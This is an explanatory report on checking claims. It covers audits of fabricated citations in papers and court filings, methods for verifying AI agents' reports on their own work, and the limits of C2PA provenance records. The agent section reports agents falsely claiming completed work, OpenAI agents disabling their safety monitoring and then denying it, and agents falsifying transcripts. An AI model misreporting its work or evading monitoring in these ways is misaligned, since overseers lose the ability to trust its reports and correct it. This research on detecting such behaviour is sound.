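In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models led to no identifiable work. In November he withdrew the figure. A reader had asked how it fitted with the paper's own breakdown of the failures, and when İlter looked again he found that his software had produced most of them. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, documents four errors:

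- **Broken identifiers.** Extracting text from PDFs often removed the space after a DOI. The program then read the next word as part of the code, looked up the result and recorded a failure.
- **Missing papers.** The program extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers, which together contained a third of all the references.
- **Irreproducible averages.** İlter could not reproduce the figures for individual papers from the archived data.
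- **A wrong date range.** The papers covered four and a half months, not the 16 months he had reported, so his claim of a stable long-term rate had no basis.

For the new version, he read the reference lists from the source files authors had uploaded, which avoids PDF extraction. He also separated "not found" from "not checked", so a failed search no longer counted as evidence against a reference. Of 9,012 checkable references, 13 were fabricated (0.14%, 95% confidence interval 0.08% to 0.25%).

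İlter then traced the 939 flagged citations behind the original 17.0%. The automatic check confirmed 652 as real works. Another 208 matched no reference and seem to have been fragments of tables, captions and broken lines. None of the 939 was a fabricated reference, so the first version had missed every fabrication, including nine in papers it had failed to read.

The 0.14% figure has limits too. İlter prepared the verdicts with help from Anthropic's Claude and was the only person to review them. The confidence interval also treats each reference as independent, although 11 of the 13 fabrications came from two papers. One more paper with seven fabrications, as many as the worst paper had, would have raised the rate to about 0.2%. The gap between 0.14% and the 0.39% that Zhao and colleagues estimate for arXiv is therefore less informative than it looks.

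### Chimeric references

Nine of the 13 fabrications were what İlter calls chimeric references. Their parts are plausible and some come from real publications, but together they describe a work that does not exist. One cites Self-Refine, a real 2023 paper, with the correct arXiv number but an invented author list and the words "with GPT-4" added to the title.

These references can pass every automatic check. The arXiv number for Self-Refine leads to a real paper, so a program that tests only identifiers would accept the citation. Eight of the 13 fabrications had titles similar enough to real ones for İlter's software to class them as partial matches. Comparing authors flagged only two of the nine chimeric references. For five of the others, the search could not find the real work from the altered title, so the software had no correct author list to compare. İlter found them by reading the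 entries.

Denny and colleagues found the same mixture. Of the 30 fabricated references they identified, 17 combined a real title with false details, including at least one false author in every case. One gave a real paper's correct title and DOI but listed three well-known computing scholars as its authors, none of whom wrote it. Searching for titles alone would have caught none of the 17, which suggests that the audits by Zhao and colleagues and by Topaz and colleagues miss many fabrications of this kind.

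A chimeric reference does not prove that its author used AI. İlter notes that faulty memory or a badly filled reference manager can produce similar errors, although such slips are a less likely explanation when the same invented co-authors appear in different entries.

### Which audits share the problem

The reliability of the other audits depends mainly on where they got their reference lists and on how much people checked:

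| Audit | Source of the references | Human review | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| İlter, first version | PDFs | None | Counts software errors as fabrications |
| Zhao and colleagues | Source files and structured records, plus PDFs for 39% of arXiv papers | Samples | A baseline that drifts |
| Topaz and colleagues | Structured records | Some | Skips references without identifiers |
| Sakai and colleagues | PDFs | Every flagged paper | Misses references that the software failed to extract |
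| Denny and colleagues | The publisher's records | Every candidate | Checks few references to works outside the field |

Zhao and colleagues' arXiv estimate is the most vulnerable of the large results to errors from PDFs. These errors cancel out if they are as common in 2025 as in 2022, but the effect is only 0.39%, so even a small change in the error rate would matter. Comparing the excess between papers with source files and papers with only PDFs would be a good test.

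Structured records also contain errors. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors seemed not to match the publisher's data. In 229 of them, the printed paper was correct and the publisher's copy of its reference list was wrong.

### Counting court decisions

*AI Hallucination Cases*, a database Damien Charlotin started in April 2025, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. Most involve fake citations to earlier cases, but the database also includes false quotations and misrepresented rulings.

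Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) describes the growth during 2025 as an explosion. By November 2026 Charlotin had found 2,334 cases, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. But the quarterly numbers for 2026 were falling:

| Quarter of 2026 | Cases |
|---|---|
| First | 462 |
| Second | 435 |
| Third | 376 |
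| Fourth, up to late November | 117 |

These quarters total 1,390 cases, more than all earlier years combined. If the decline is real, it is recent and started from a very high level.

Counts for recent quarters are always too low at first, because Charlotin needs time to find the decisions. In May 2026 he told Scientific American (*AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*) that the flow had levelled off at "around 350, 400 decisions a quarter". The count for the first quarter of 2026 is now 462, which is 16% to 32% higher. If the third quarter's count of 376 grew by the same proportion, it would reach about 434 to 496, and there would be no decline. He was speaking roughly about the previous two or three months, so this shows only that late additions could be large enough to erase the decline.

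A count of UK cases by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) rose from 76 entries in early September 2026, in *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, to 100 by late October, in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*. This increase is no evidence that fake citations became more common in those eight weeks. A running total can only rise, and its pace depends on when Lee writes. He added 13 decisions in the October article alone, and readers send him some of the cases. The tracker also includes suspected and disputed incidents, and more than one entry can concern the same judgment.

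Changes in detection can also create a false trend. Legal databases attach warnings to decisions that discuss invented cases, and researchers find these decisions by searching for the wording of the warnings. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes an alert on the Westlaw database that stopped working when the wording changed. Anyone who relied on that alert would have stopped seeing new decisions, even though courts were still issuing them. Better checking makes fake citations appear more common, because judges and opposing lawyers find ones they would once have missed.

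### Fewer invented cases or subtler errors

Charlotin largely credits the decline to better AI models and tools. He also thinks the problem is smaller than its publicity suggests, telling Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, a guide from the legal software company Clio, supports him with a rough estimate of one documented incident for every 41,000 US court cases filed since 2023. But the estimate counts only incidents that someone caught, and many of those court cases involved no use of AI.

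His explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of the models behind free ChatGPT. The models improved substantially from GPT-3.5 to the early versions of GPT-4o, then stopped improving. GPT-5.1 invented or garbled 6.57% of its citations, significantly more than the best earlier models. Newer models also cited more cases per document, so even a constant error rate would produce more errors in each filing.

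Free models matter because many of the people in the database have no lawyer. Vaquill AI, another legal software company, counted 885 self-represented litigants among the database's 1,492 US entries in October 2026. But GPT-5.1 is no longer a current model, so its results don't show whether models improved during 2026. Lawyers may also have become more careful as courts imposed heavier penalties.

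Another possibility is that AI now makes errors that are harder to notice. Robert cites a November report in *Texas Lawyer* suggesting that subtler errors may be replacing invented cases. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had already said in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of law. Charlotin's database includes such errors, so a shift towards them would lower his count only if courts caught fewer of them. Courts probably do catch fewer, because checking a quotation means reading the judgment, not just looking up whether the case exists.

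Liu and colleagues tested this difference by planting errors in real legal briefs from before 2022 and asking GPT-5, which had access to legal databases and the web, to find them. It caught every non-existent case and 84% of the misrepresented ones, but only 18% of the wrong page references. Free databases often leave out the official page numbers, so the record needed to check a page reference exists but is hard to reach. If AI errors are shifting toward this kind, the number of fake cases could fall while the share of claims that readers can't check grows.

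### What the series say about the trend

There is strong evidence that nonexistent references became more common in academic papers up to early 2026. Four audits compared papers from different dates, and all found an increase, though they used different methods and covered several fields. Parsing errors can't explain the rise in computational linguistics, because people confirmed a fabricated reference in every paper counted. How common these references are is much less certain, since estimates for biomedicine differ by a factor of forty.

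There is little academic evidence about the rest of 2026. The Lancet figures stop in February, and the computing education data stop in April. Badalova and Mayr report that organizers of the 2026 computational linguistics conference ACL found citations to non-existent works in more than 100 accepted papers. The organizers checked these papers before publication, so their count is not directly comparable with Sakai and colleagues' counts. Papers also take months to appear, so many published in early 2026 would have been written with models from 2025 or earlier, and an improvement in newer models may not be visible yet.

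The court series is more recent but less reliable. It shows rapid growth through 2025 and probably a plateau in 2026. It is too early to say whether a decline has begun. Comparing quarterly counts taken at the same delay, such as eight weeks after each quarter ended, would remove much of the distortion caused by reporting lag.

None of these series measures how often AI systems fabricate references in ordinary use, since nobody knows how many references people obtain from them. If people obtained three times as many references while the fabrication rate halved, the number of fabricated references would still rise by 50%. The number of fake references in papers and court filings can therefore grow while the systems become more accurate.

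## Checking what AI agents say about their own work

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks in many steps, for example by editing files and running programs. When an agent finishes, it usually writes a short report with claims such as "the tests pass" or "accuracy was 84%". A bibliographic index can show that a cited article doesn't exist, but no index or encyclopedia covers what an agent did. The only records are those that software kept at the time: a log of the agent's commands, the files it wrote, the history of changes to the code, or a tool's output. If nothing recorded a step, a claim about it may never be resolved.

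### One report, claim by claim

Suppose the volunteers who run the railway station's website ask an agent to fix its timetable page, which shows Sunday trains on Saturdays. The agent reports: "I read all 12 files and changed the date calculation. All 48 tests pass. The page now loads in 0.84 seconds. The fix is live. A time-zone setting caused the error."

| Claim | Record that would settle it | What it shows | Verdict |
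|---|---|---|---|
| Read all 12 files | Log of commands | The agent opened nine | Contradicted |
| Changed the date calculation | Code history | The edit is there | Supported |
| All 48 tests pass | Output of the test program | 48 passes after the last edit | Supported |
| Page loads in 0.84 seconds | File of timing results | 0.84 was the old page's time | Contradicted |
| The fix is live | Version number on the web server | No record kept | Unresolved |
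| A time-zone setting caused the error | A run with only that setting changed | No such run | Unresolved |

The supported share is 2/6, or 33%, and factual precision is 2/4, or 50%. The volunteers could look at the website today, but that wouldn't show whether the fix was live when the agent wrote its report.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) describe similar errors in real reports, taken from logged conversations between software developers and agents. One agent ran a code checker, kept only a line of its output, which recorded that it had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and reported "All clean". That line showed that the checker had run but not whether it had found errors, and a later check found one. Another agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent its changes to the wrong place. A third reported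 a fix as "deployed and healthy" when the health check was for an older version.

The researchers found these cases by looking for claims that the agent admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. Of 395 such claims, 56 (14%) stayed unresolved because the records did not establish the state of the work. The agent overstated its success in 69% of the other 339, often by claiming a broad result based on a real but narrower one.

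To estimate how common the problem is, Yang and colleagues took a separate sample of 435 reports and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37%). The accuracy figures for their automatic detector imply that about a fifth of the individual claims were unfaithful. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond the records. Claims of the second kind can still be true, so the 37% is not the share of reports that contain a falsehood. The logs also came from developers who chose to publish them, and agents may behave differently on private company projects.

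### Numbers in papers written by agents

The 0.84 seconds in the example is a real measurement, but of a different page from the one in the claim. Anyone who searched the agent's files for "0.84" would find it and might accept the claim.

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, looked for this kind of error in scientific papers by AI agents. The papers came from *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark in which nine agents each tackled 15 open research problems. An AI judge passed only 21 of the 135 papers for research integrity. The benchmark also published the agents' files, which allowed the researchers to build a program that traces a paper's numbers to their sources:

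1. **Find the claims.** The checker extracts numbers that have a decimal point, percent sign or exponent and at least two significant digits. It keeps the surrounding words or, in a table, the row label, column header and caption.
2. **Index the evidence.** It lists the numbers in result files and logs, with the words that label them. It ignores the paper, the agent's notes and its code, because a number there doesn't show that an experiment produced it.
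3. **Match the values.** An entry matches if it rounds to the number in the paper, so 0.87487 matches 0.8749.
4. **Compare the words.** The checker scores how well the entry's label fits the claim, and requires a score of at least 0.12.
5. **Try decoys.** It moves the number up and down by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units in the last decimal place and scores these ten false values in the same way. For 0.4583, they run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The checker certifies the claim only if the real value outscores every decoy.

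The score in the fourth step is:

score = shared words / (√words in either context × √words in the claim's context)

If a claim has nine context words, an entry has four, and they share three, the score is 3 / (√10 × √9), or 0.32. The decoys guard against coincidental matches, because in a large grid of similar results almost any number would match an entry with a suitable label.

In one paper, an entropy of 0.8749 bits matched an entry labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits" with a score of 0.38. No decoy scored as high, so the checker certified the claim. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries. The best match was a configuration setting and scored only 0.11, so the checker did not certify the claim.

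To test the checker, annotators labeled 256 numbers from 18 papers without seeing its verdicts. They called a number traceable if a result file gave it for the quantity that the paper described. Setting aside 45 that were not results, the researchers calculated three measures:

- Precision is the share of certified claims that are traceable.
- Recall is the share of traceable claims that the checker certifies.
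- Coverage is the share of all claims that it certifies.

Precision, recall and coverage here describe the checker, unlike citation precision and citation recall, which describe the text being checked. The researchers tested the checker on papers they had held back until they fixed its settings. After weighting for how they drew the sample, precision was 95%, recall 34% and coverage 23%. Because recall is low, an uncertified claim is unresolved rather than contradicted. Annotators could trace 19 of the 31 uncertified claims in that sample.

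The next table compares methods on 129 claims that the researchers had not used for tuning. Recall is higher here because the sample deliberately included extra certified claims.

| Method | Claims accepted | Of those, traceable | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value appears anywhere in the files | 127 | 94 | 74% | 100% |
| Similarity of meaning, without decoys | 21 | 20 | 95% | 21% |
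| Similarity of meaning, with decoys | 54 | 40 | 74% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 as verifier | 102 | 91 | 89% | 97% |
| The checker | 57 | 51 | 89% | 54% |
| The checker and Claude Opus 5.5 agree | 52 | 51 | 98% | 54% |

Searching for the value alone is almost useless, because it accepts nearly everything. Claude Opus 5.5 found far more of the traceable numbers than the checker did, but it also accepted more unsupported ones. Across all 211 labeled results, it accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, while the checker accepted seven.

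### Invented or misplaced

Of those 53 unsupported numbers, 47 appeared in the agent's files as something else, such as a standard deviation that the paper presented as a mean. The other six did not appear in the files, though an agent may have computed some of them without saving them. After weighting, 81% of the unsupported numbers had a match elsewhere in the files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that agents in this benchmark mostly mislabel real numbers and seldom report numbers that have no source.

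The labels may undercount invented numbers, because an invented number would usually match something in the files too. When the researchers tested false values they had made up, 88% matched an entry somewhere. One paper's multiplier of 1.57 matched only a timer reading of 1.57 seconds, which looks like a coincidence. Other matches are more convincing evidence of a misplaced number, such as a score of 0.9992 that a paper reported for its new method but that belonged to the comparison method. Misplaced numbers are clearly common, but the share of invented ones could be well above one in five.

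Software that copies each number into a paper directly from a labeled result file would prevent many misplaced numbers, but an agent could still invent a number in the prose it writes.

The checker certified 76% of the numbers in papers by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 63% in those by GPT-5.6 Sol and 8% to 17% in those by the other seven agents. The researchers attribute the gap to how traceable the numbers are, but some of it must come from the checker. With a recall of 34%, it would certify only about a third of the numbers in a perfectly traceable paper, so it evidently recognizes the two OpenAI agents' numbers more easily.

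Pass rates also depend on the judge. GPT-6 Astra was both the benchmark's official judge and one of the agents. On a sample of 30 papers, it passed six and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12. Both judges rated the OpenAI agents' papers the cleanest.

### How often agents falsely report success

In April 2025, the research group Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model had claimed to take actions it never took, an early documented case of this behavior in an AI system. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI traced the false claims to training that rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI responded by giving models impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure.

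Smyth and colleagues' own test, OverclaimBench, uses tasks that are long but possible. They asked agents to review a collection of files, such as the code of a billing service, and to describe what the review had covered. A program then compared each report with the log. It counted a file as read if even one line unique to that file had reached the agent. The results cover 1,140 runs by 12 models:

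| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 32.1% |
| Missed files and admitted it | 13.3% |
| Missed files and did not mention it | 18.7% |
| Missed files and claimed a complete review | 35.9% |

Of the incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading because the agent either falsely claimed the review was complete or didn't say it was incomplete. For the three GPT-5.6 models, the figure was 93.6%. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had read something from every file.

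Omissions are a problem for any method that splits a text into claims, because they leave no claim to check. Grok 4.6 falsely claimed completeness in only 10% of its incomplete reviews, but in another 66% it didn't mention that the review was incomplete. Counting only false claims would make it look like the most honest of the 12 models.

Other measurements give very different rates, partly because they divide by different things:

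- Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' completion claims with the final state of a database. On a set of tasks involving personal apps, 75.8% of failures came with a false claim of success. This is a share of failures, not of all tasks.
- *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) confirmed between 17 and 55 false completion claims per model. Some occurred in runs that had fully passed, so good work can still come with a false report.
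- Anthropic's June 2026 system card, a document about a model's tests and risks, gives a rate of dishonest coding summaries of 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4.6% for Claude Fable 5, according to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026).

In OverclaimBench, Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of 100 runs. The two tests use different tasks, so neither figure is wrong, but a low rate on a company's own test doesn't guarantee a low rate elsewhere. OverclaimBench probably overstates the problem in ordinary use. Its designers chose large, scattered collections of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims.

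None of this establishes a trend. The fall from 65.2% to 4.6% is encouraging, but the two figures come from models in different product lines. By contrast, Yang and colleagues cite an analysis by Tang and colleagues that found inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of agents' misbehavior in developers' sessions. That share would also grow if other kinds of misbehavior became rarer.

### What logs cannot settle

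An agent's claim that "I reviewed the file carefully" is much harder to check than "I opened the file", because a log can show that the file's contents reached the agent but not that the agent paid proper attention to them. In OverclaimBench, agents failed to report a planted defect 17% of the time even when all the evidence for it had reached them.

An agent's motives are even harder to check. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring during their tasks and that one had then falsely denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the reason for the agents' behavior remained unknown.

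Many logs include the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, but that may not be the reasoning that produced the action. In tests of a version of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic looked for signs that the model was thinking about how its work would be graded. Tools that translate the model's internal activity into text found such signs far more often than a monitor that read its written reasoning. The size of the gap is uncertain because the monitor searched for a narrower set of signs and the translation tools can be wrong. Written reasoning may also be becoming less useful as a record, as OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

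### When a log counts as an external record

A log is an external record only if something other than the agent writes it. In OverclaimBench, the researchers' software captured every command and its result. The result files in *Into the Unknown* are weaker evidence because the agents' own programs wrote them. A certified number matches the agent's files, but the experiment that produced it may still be flawed.

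The agent must also be unable to change the log. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI agents, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Anyone who checked the agents' claims against those parts would have been comparing them with the agents' own output.

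Finally, someone outside the company that runs the agent has to be able to read the log. Yang and colleagues could do their study because developers had published their sessions, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues could do theirs because the benchmark's files were public. A customer who receives only the final report can't check it, so a claim that the company can support from its complete log can remain unresolved for the customer.

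## C2PA and other records of where a file came from

The log of an agent's work usually stays with the company that runs it. A photograph, video or document can instead carry its own record, with a signature that lets readers detect later changes. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, develops the main format for these records. Each signed record is called a manifest, and apps show it to users as Content Credentials. Few files have one so far, and a valid manifest proves less than many people assume.

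### One photograph, from camera to website

Suppose a volunteer photographs the railway station with a camera that supports C2PA. Version 2.3 of the specification, from C2PA (2026), sets out what the camera does:

1. It makes statements about the photograph, which C2PA calls assertions. They can include the camera model, the GPS location and a thumbnail of the image.
2. It computes a hash, a short code derived from the file's bytes. If anyone changes those bytes later, the hash will almost certainly come out different.
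3. It lists the assertions, including the hash, and signs the list with a secret key. A certificate identifies the holder of the key.
4. It embeds the assertions, the list and the signature in the JPEG file as a manifest.

C2PA calls the signed list of assertions a "claim", but each assertion is a separate claim in the usual sense of a statement that someone can check.

The volunteer then crops and brightens the picture in an editing program. This changes the pixels, so the camera's hash no longer matches. The program computes a new hash, records the two edits and signs a second manifest with its own key. The second manifest lists the original photograph as an ingredient and refers to the camera's manifest, which stays in the file.

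Anyone can now open the photograph in a validator, a program or website that checks manifests. The validator starts with the latest manifest and asks three main questions:

- Does the file still produce the hash in the manifest?
- Does the signature fit the signed list?
- Does the certificate come from an issuer that the validator trusts, and was it valid at the time of signing?

If all three answers are yes, the validator shows the assertions and the signer to the user. Only the latest manifest has a hash that matches the current file, so to know that the volunteer cropped out an empty platform and not a person, a reader has to trust the editing program's record or see the original.

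Finally, the volunteer uploads the picture to a website that shrinks images. If the website supports C2PA, it can add a third manifest that records the resizing. Otherwise it may keep the old manifest, which will fail the hash check, or discard it and leave an ordinary JPEG. C2PA acknowledges in its security guidance that the format doesn't protect against someone removing the manifest completely.

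### What a valid manifest shows

A valid manifest shows that the holder of a particular key signed certain statements about a file, and that the protected parts of the file have not changed since. It does not show that the statements are true. C2PA's guiding principles limit the specification to checking whether assertions belong to the file, are correctly formed and have not been tampered with.

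The station photograph might appear with the caption "Passengers wait for the last train". The manifest can support the claim that a certain model of camera took the picture, but if the people on the platform are volunteers at a clean-up day, nothing in the manifest contradicts the caption. A camera can also photograph a screen showing an AI-generated image and sign an accurate record of doing so.

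Some of the confusion comes from the word "authenticity" in the coalition's name. The specification defines it as a set of facts that software can verify as untampered. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, an April 2026 security analysis, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues use the word for whether the content truthfully represents events, which is closer to what most readers would expect. They say promotional material and public statements by C2PA's advocates have sometimes overstated what the technology does.

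### Text and documents

C2PA began with media files but also covers text. Manifests fit easily into PDFs and Office documents, which already have room for metadata. Plain text has none, so version 2.4 of the specification offers three methods, which a software library called *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* puts into practice:

- For web pages, the manifest or a link to it goes into the HTML code.
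- For source code and similar files, it goes into a comment that the computer ignores. writerslogic's *c2pa-structured-text*, another library, shows such a comment with a web link between lines that mark its beginning and end.
- For other plain text, it becomes a string of invisible characters.

The third method uses variation selectors, which are Unicode characters with no visible form of their own. *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026) explains that there are 256 of them, one for each possible value of a byte. Software can therefore translate a manifest into invisible text one byte at a time. The characters can survive copying and pasting, but retyping the text removes them, and a program that cleans up unusual characters could delete them.

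AI companies can also watermark text, usually by slightly shifting which words the model chooses. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) warn that all text watermarks are vulnerable to paraphrasing and work less well on short passages.

None of these methods changes how many of an answer's claims readers can check. If the chatbot had signed its answer about the railway station, the manifest would show which company's system wrote it. The answer would still have 16 checkable claims, and the four unresolved ones, including the one about the ship's carpenter, would stay unresolved.

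### The April 2026 security analysis

Golaszewski and colleagues, mostly from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, examined C2PA's specification, several validators and the program that certifies products. They found that the specification makes only two security claims, and argue that a reliable system needs three more:

| Goal | Does C2PA claim it? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Claim integrity | Yes | Validators can detect tampering with the manifest |
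| Weak file integrity | Yes | Validators can detect changes to the protected part of the file |
| Timestamp agreement | No | The signing device and the validator agree on the time |
| Validator consistency | No | Validators with the same version and trust lists reach the same result |
| Strong file integrity | No | Validators can detect changes anywhere in the file |

The analysis concludes that C2PA achieves none of the five. The main reason is that validators don't have to check whether an issuer has revoked a certificate. Revocation is the normal remedy when someone steals or misuses a signing key, and a validator that skips the check will accept forgeries made with that key.

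C2PA made checking whether a certificate has been revoked optional, to protect privacy. The only method it allows is asking the issuer about a particular certificate, which can reveal that someone is examining a file signed with it. Golaszewski and colleagues recommend lists of revoked certificates instead, because a validator can download them without revealing which certificate it is checking, but the specification prohibits these lists.

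A second weakness is the exclusion range, a part of the file that the hash leaves out. It lets people remove private information, such as a GPS location, without invalidating the signature, but it also lets them change that information. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone puts the location in an exclusion range. When the researchers inserted a false location into one of its photographs, a validator displayed it without detecting the change. A person could therefore give a genuine, signed photograph of one railway station the coordinates of another.

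Timestamps have a similar problem. An independent service can sign a statement of when a manifest was signed, but the manifest's signed data does not refer to that statement. Someone can therefore remove the statement and attach another, for example to make an old photograph look recent.

Manifests can also fail validation as they age. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. According to the specification, a photograph's manifest "would remain valid indefinitely". Such failures are partly due to expired certificates. US federal law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, so a manifest that fails after 12 months is poorly suited to those records.

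These demonstrations show what an attacker could do, but they do not measure how many manifests in circulation are false. They are most worrying in uses such as court evidence, where someone has a strong motive to forge a record. Golaszewski and colleagues based the technical study on version 2.2 of the specification and an early version of the certification program. Version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro incorporated some of their suggestions, but the researchers say that version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

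### Nikon's revoked certificates

Nikon's case illustrates the effect of making revocation checks optional. In August 2025, Nikon added C2PA to its Z6 III camera. Within days, the photographer Adam Horshack found a flaw in the multiple-exposure mode that let the camera sign pictures it had not taken.

Horshack later used AI to make an image of a pug flying an aeroplane, converted it to Nikon's raw format and got the camera to sign it. The signed file was an exact digital copy of the AI image, not a photograph of a screen. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), Nikon suspended the service and told users in September that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued for the feature.

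That did not solve the problem, because validators skipped the revocation check by default. When Horshack turned the check on, they correctly rejected his images. He told PetaPixel that Nikon had done everything it could, and he asked the developers of one widely used tool to change its default.

Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November 2025. Months later, they ran a signed AI image from the camera through two certified validators. Adobe's validator showed the signature as valid and Verifieddit showed it as invalid, but neither showed the revocation. A newsroom could have got either result, depending on which website it used.

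### A valid manifest and a contradictory watermark

A watermark is a signal hidden in a file's pixels or sound. Some AI companies add one to everything their systems generate. Unlike a manifest, a watermark can survive a screenshot or a change of format, because it is part of the image or audio.

Manifest validators don't check watermarks, or vice versa, so an image can pass both checks even when its manifest and watermark conflict. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*. They generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, gave each a 256-bit watermark, and signed copies with a manifest that recorded only an edit in a photo editor. Both checks succeeded, although the watermark identified the image as AI-generated and the manifest didn't indicate this.

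The researchers left out the field that states the type of source, and C2PA does not require signers to declare that AI made an image. They did not have to break any encryption. They signed with a certificate they had issued themselves, so a validator with a strict trust list would have warned that the signer was not recognized. To produce a more convincing fake, someone would need a recognized editing program that signs its output without checking where the picture came from.

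Their remedy is to read both signals together:

| | Detector finds an AI watermark | Detector finds no watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Valid manifest | The two agree if the manifest discloses AI, and conflict if it doesn't | The manifest is the only evidence |
| No valid manifest | Evidence of AI, but no history | No evidence either way |

The researchers counted a watermark as present if the detector recovered at least 192 of its 256 bits (75%). An image without the watermark would match about 128 bits by chance, with a standard deviation of 8 if the bits are independent, so an accidental match is extremely unlikely. The combined check sorted all 3,500 test images correctly, including 1,500 that the researchers had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot.

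That perfect score depends on knowing which watermark to look for. A verifier outside the laboratory would need a detector for every AI company's watermark. Young and colleagues advise companies to add safeguards before making detectors public, because an attacker could keep altering an image until the detector no longer found the watermark.

### The case for C2PA and ways to recover a lost manifest

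C2PA's supporters argue that the format is useful even though it is voluntary and incomplete. C2PA (2025) says its specifications aim for global, opt-in adoption by many kinds of people, organizations and devices. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* points to Google's Pixel 10, which brought signed photographs to ordinary phone users, and says that certification makes products behave consistently and predictably. That review was published before the April analysis, so it does not respond to it. The contradictory verdicts on the Nikon image are evidence against its claim about consistency.

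Young and colleagues make a more qualified case in a report from Microsoft, which helped to found C2PA. They accept that attackers can make AI-generated media look genuine and genuine media look AI-generated. For example, someone could use an AI tool to change a small patch of sky in a real news photograph. An accurate manifest would then record the use of AI, and a website that displayed only "AI-modified" would cast doubt on the whole picture. They therefore recommend showing which part of the image was edited.

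It also recommends that public validators display only results in which they can have high confidence. There are two ways to reach that standard:

1. The file still has a manifest, created and signed in a secure environment, and it passes validation.
2. The manifest has gone, but a watermark contains an identification number. The validator uses the number to find a copy of the manifest in an online database.

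If the station photograph had such a watermark, a reader could recover its history even after the website discarded the manifest. Determined attackers can remove many watermarks, so this method works best against accidental loss.

A fingerprint is another way to find a lost manifest. Software computes it from the visible or audible content, so nobody has to add anything to the file beforehand. It stays much the same when someone resizes the picture, unlike the hash in a manifest. But two different pictures can have similar fingerprints, and searching a huge database takes a lot of computing. Young and colleagues recommend fingerprints for investigations where a person examines the match, not for automatic public labels.

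An ordinary camera without an internet connection can't give high-confidence results unless its hardware has a secure area for keys and signing. Since C2PA version 2.3, certificates can state how secure the signing device is. Websites still have to decide how to explain this to users, and a label that users misread could affect what they believe.

### How many files have a manifest

Published counts of images with C2PA manifests are much scarcer than product announcements. The most direct count comes from Metawatch, a project of the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for news organizations. Metawatch collects images from websites and checks them for manifests. In its latest published count, dated 1 July 2026 and reported in IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) had one.

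Thirteen of the 15 manifests were valid. One certificate had expired, and one image had changed after signing, which usually happens when a website's delivery network compresses its pictures.

Most of the sites Metawatch names are news sites, such as *The Kathmandu Post* and *The Astana Times*, but IPTC does not explain how it chose them. Four of the 15 images came from IPTC's own website, and without them the share would be about 0.16%. The figure is therefore a rough indication for a group of mainly news websites, not an estimate for the whole internet or social media.

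The share rose from 0.10% on 3 June (five of about 5,000 images) to 0.22% on 15 June (15 of about 6,800). With counts this small, a few newly added sites could account for the increase.

Metawatch also can't tell whether an image never had a manifest or lost it on the way. The two possibilities combine in a simple formula:

share of viewed files with a manifest = share signed at the start × share of manifests that survive

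The second factor is a version of what *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls durability, the probability that a signal remains readable after the changes a file typically undergoes. Readers would find a manifest on 0.5% of pictures if cameras and programs signed 10% of them and 5% of those manifests survived, or if they signed 1% and half survived. The remedy in the first case is for websites to preserve more manifests, and in the second it is for more cameras and programs to sign pictures.

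In the first case, if watermarks let readers recover 60% of the lost manifests, the share of pictures with a usable manifest would rise from 0.5% to 6.2%.

### What happens on social media

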